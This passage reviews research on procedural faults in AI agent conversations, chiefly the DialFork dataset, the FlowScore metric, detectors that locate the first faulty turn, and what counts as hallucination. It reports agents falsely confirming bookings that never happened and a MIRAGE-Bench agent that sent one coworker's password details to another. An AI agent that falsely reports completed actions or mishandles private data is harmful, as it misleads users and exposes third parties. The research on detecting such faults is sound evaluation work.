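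For individual conversations, they propose FlowScore. An embedding model first converts each turn into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Let S(i, j) be the similarity between turn i of one conversation and turn j of the other. Then

P = the average, over all turns i, of the highest S(i, j)

R = the average, over all turns j, of the highest S(i, j)

FlowScore = 1 − 2PR ÷ (P + R)

A FlowScore of 0 means that every turn in each conversation has a perfect match in the other. Suppose a correct train conversation has three agent turns and a faulty one has two, with these similarities (the user's turns are left out for simplicity):

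| Correct conversation | Faulty: asks for the day | Faulty: asks for feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the day | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Offers a train | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Confirms the booking | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The best matches for the three correct turns are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4, so P is 0.6. The best matches for the two faulty turns are 1.0 and 0.4, so R is 0.7. FlowScore is therefore 1 − 0.84 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.35.

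Now suppose the faulty agent says the same three things as the correct one but in reverse order, confirming the booking before it offers a train. Every turn still has a perfect match, so FlowScore is 0 and the two conversations count as identical. This happens because the tested version embeds each turn separately. Burdisso and colleagues say an embedding model that used the surrounding turns could fix this, but they know of no publicly available one.

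The test of FlowScore was to rank the four forks of each correct conversation by their distance from the original, for one type of fault at a time. The fork that leaves the original earliest should be the most distant, and the one that leaves latest should be the closest. FlowScore put about 91% to 92% of pairs of forks in the right order, depending on the embedding model. Comparing single embeddings of whole conversations put 76% to 87% in the right order.

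This test may exaggerate how well FlowScore measures procedure. Each faulty conversation shares its opening with the correct one, so a later fault leaves more turns that match almost perfectly. Counting only the identical opening turns put 84% of pairs in the right order, even though small rewordings broke some of the matches. Burdisso and colleagues point out that FlowScore did better than this count with every embedding model. But FlowScore also tolerates rewording, so it may have benefited from the same overlap. Real conversations lack this overlap because they don't come with a correct version that has the same opening.

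FlowScore also agreed less closely with the volunteers' ratings (a rank correlation of 0.58) than a simpler method that averages the embeddings of all the turns (0.67). That comparison mixes different tasks and types of fault, so it doesn't show which method is better.

### Finding the first faulty turn

An operator who wants to step in during a live conversation needs to know when it starts to go wrong. Burdisso and colleagues tested simple detectors that check each turn as it arrives. The one in the table below uses 1,061 correct conversations to estimate how likely each step is after the previous two. It flags the first turn whose probability falls below a threshold. For example, if the agent has just learned the route and the day, a search would be likely and a request for feedback very unlikely.

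They also asked five language models to read each complete conversation and name the first faulty turn, with and without the task flow. The table shows three of the models. The average error counts turns by both speakers.

| Detector | Average error in turns | Faulty conversations flagged | Correct conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the first turn | 5.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Live detector | 2.0 | 93.9% | 12.5% |
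| Llama 3.3 70B without the flow | 4.5 | 80.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with the flow | 1.8 | 93.9% | 21.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 without the flow | 5.2 | 78.2% | 12.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 with the flow | 2.6 | 92.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B without the flow | 6.5 | 72.4% | 20.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with the flow | 2.6 | 96.9% | 81.6% |

Without the flow, two of the five models had a larger average error than a rule that always names the first turn. This is understandable, since a question about live departures looks wrong only to someone who knows that the agent should be booking a ticket. The flow cut the average error by at least half for all five models. But with it, every model also flagged more correct conversations as wrong, and GPT-OSS-20B flagged most of the correct ones.

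Without access to the flow, the live detector did nearly as well as the best language model, but it was trained on correct conversations that the same model had written for the same tasks. An operator's past conversations would be more varied and might contain faults. False alarms also ranged from about 3% to 46% depending on the embedding model. The researchers reported their main results with the embedding model that had scored best on the test conversations, which makes those results look slightly better than they should.

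The live detector's average error in locating a fault was 0.9 turns for a replaced goal but 4.1 for a conflicting constraint. A single request to confirm the departure station looks normal, and the problem becomes clear only when the agent keeps asking.

A false-alarm rate of 12.5% would be a serious problem in practice. Suppose 50 of an operator's 1,000 conversations are faulty. At the rates in the table, the live detector would flag about 47 of them, along with about 119 of the 950 correct ones, so only 28% of its flags would be right. In DialFork, 16 of every 17 conversations are faulty, so false alarms make up a much smaller share of the flags.

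These were fairly small open models. Stronger ones might do better, but some newer models still struggle with a similar task. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), Qiu, Liu and colleagues altered records of agents' work by inserting faults such as invented tool inputs and misread results. GPT-5.4 was the best of 14 models at telling altered English records from sound ones, with 72% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. On Chinese records, the best model reached 65%. These faults are mostly plain inventions, so the test shows that long records are hard to check even for unsupported content.

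### Injected faults and real ones

The agents in DialFork made errors because the researchers instructed them to. Before each conversation, the researchers told the agent in its prompt that it might receive instructions "to induce hallucinations" and that it should follow them fully. DialFork therefore gives examples of these failures, but not evidence of why an agent would make them unprompted or how often deployed agents do.

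The conversations are also more uniform than real ones. One model wrote them all, and all 24 tasks come from STAR. Each faulty conversation contains one type of fault, which lasts until the end, whereas a real agent might skip one step and then recover, or make several kinds of mistake.

STAR's flows may also be stricter than necessary. In the flow for a doctor's appointment, the agent asks for the day, then the time, then the symptoms. Asking about symptoms first would depart from the flow, but the patient would hardly mind. This would not count as an error if the flow left the order of such questions open.

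A detector trained on injected faults may also learn to recognize the way researchers insert faults instead of the mistakes agents make on their own. Qiu and colleagues trained two small models on their altered examples. The models got better at finding similar faults but worse on examples from *AgentHallu* (2026), a separate collection of records from seven agent frameworks. For a related reason, Burdisso and colleagues kept faulty conversations out of their training set, since the faults begin at evenly spaced points and come from a short list of instructions.

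Injected faults can still be useful for comparing detectors. In Qiu and colleagues' study, models that were better at finding injected faults also tended to be better at finding natural ones. Nobody has yet shown the same for DialFork.

### Is it hallucination?

Burdisso and colleagues describe procedural hallucination as independent of factual correctness. Yet in one of their examples of a corrupted choice of steps, the agent says "Your viewing is booked!" after learning only the user's name. The agent has both skipped a step and made a false statement. Khoury and colleagues classify this kind of error as a premature confirmation.

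Other departures involve no false statement. These replies from the train agent all break its flow:

| Reply | Unsupported content | Better description |
|---|---|---|
| "How would you rate our website so far?" | None | Failure to follow instructions |
| "Just to check, you're leaving from Oxford?" | None | Failure to follow instructions, or just an unnecessary question |
| "Which of your bookings would you like to change?" | It presupposes that the user has a booking | Both, if the user has none |
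| "You're booked", before any search | It reports an action that never took place | Both |

Supporters of the wider use can point out that "hallucination" has long included output that is unfaithful to its source, and that an agent's instructions are part of its input. *HAD* (2025), which describes a set of hallucination detectors, counts doing a different task from the one requested as a faithfulness hallucination. *HalluScan* (2026) has a category called "instruction hallucination" for ignoring explicit constraints.

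An agent can also act on a false belief without putting it into words. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to message two coworkers about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the click failed. The agent assumed it had worked and sent Mark's password details to Mike. It seems reasonable to call this a hallucination because the agent acted as if Mark's chat had opened, even though a check of the message's wording might have found nothing wrong.

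The same paper says that a wrong action is a hallucination only if it results from invented or misperceived information, so a mistake caused by poor planning doesn't count. However, its list of hallucinations includes pursuing irrelevant goals, which an agent can do even when it understands its situation correctly.

Liu and colleagues separate hallucinations from other errors more consistently. In their view, an agent hallucinates when it has a false belief about its environment, such as that a web page has a Submit button when it has only Confirm and Cancel buttons. If the agent's beliefs are correct, choosing the wrong action is a planning error, and ignoring its goal is a failure to follow instructions. By this standard, "You're booked" is a hallucination but the request for feedback is not. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with business software, also separates hallucinations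 from reasoning errors. It counts false claims of having completed a task and claims about actions that do not appear in the log as hallucinations.

Extending the term also makes studies even harder to compare. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They argue for restricting the word to incorrect answers given without any sign of uncertainty. A request for feedback could not meet that definition, because such a question is neither correct nor incorrect.

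Even "procedural hallucination" has several meanings. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a model's failure to report a value that is already in the prompt. In one test, a small model gave the right value in none of 400 attempts, but in 399 when the researchers repeated the value near the question. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for answers that follow a retrieved document where it conflicts with the model's instructions, such as suggesting mascarpone for a vegan tiramisu.

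The narrower use is better for measuring unsupported content, because the two kinds of failure need different checks. To tell whether an agent has left its flow, an evaluator needs the flow or examples of correct conversations, as well as the log of tool calls. The distinction also matters when judging remedies, because an agent that follows more of the required steps, as PolicyGuide's did, may not make fewer false statements. DialFork can't be used to check for such a reduction, because it labels the type of fault and the turn where it begins, but not whether the agent said anything untrue.
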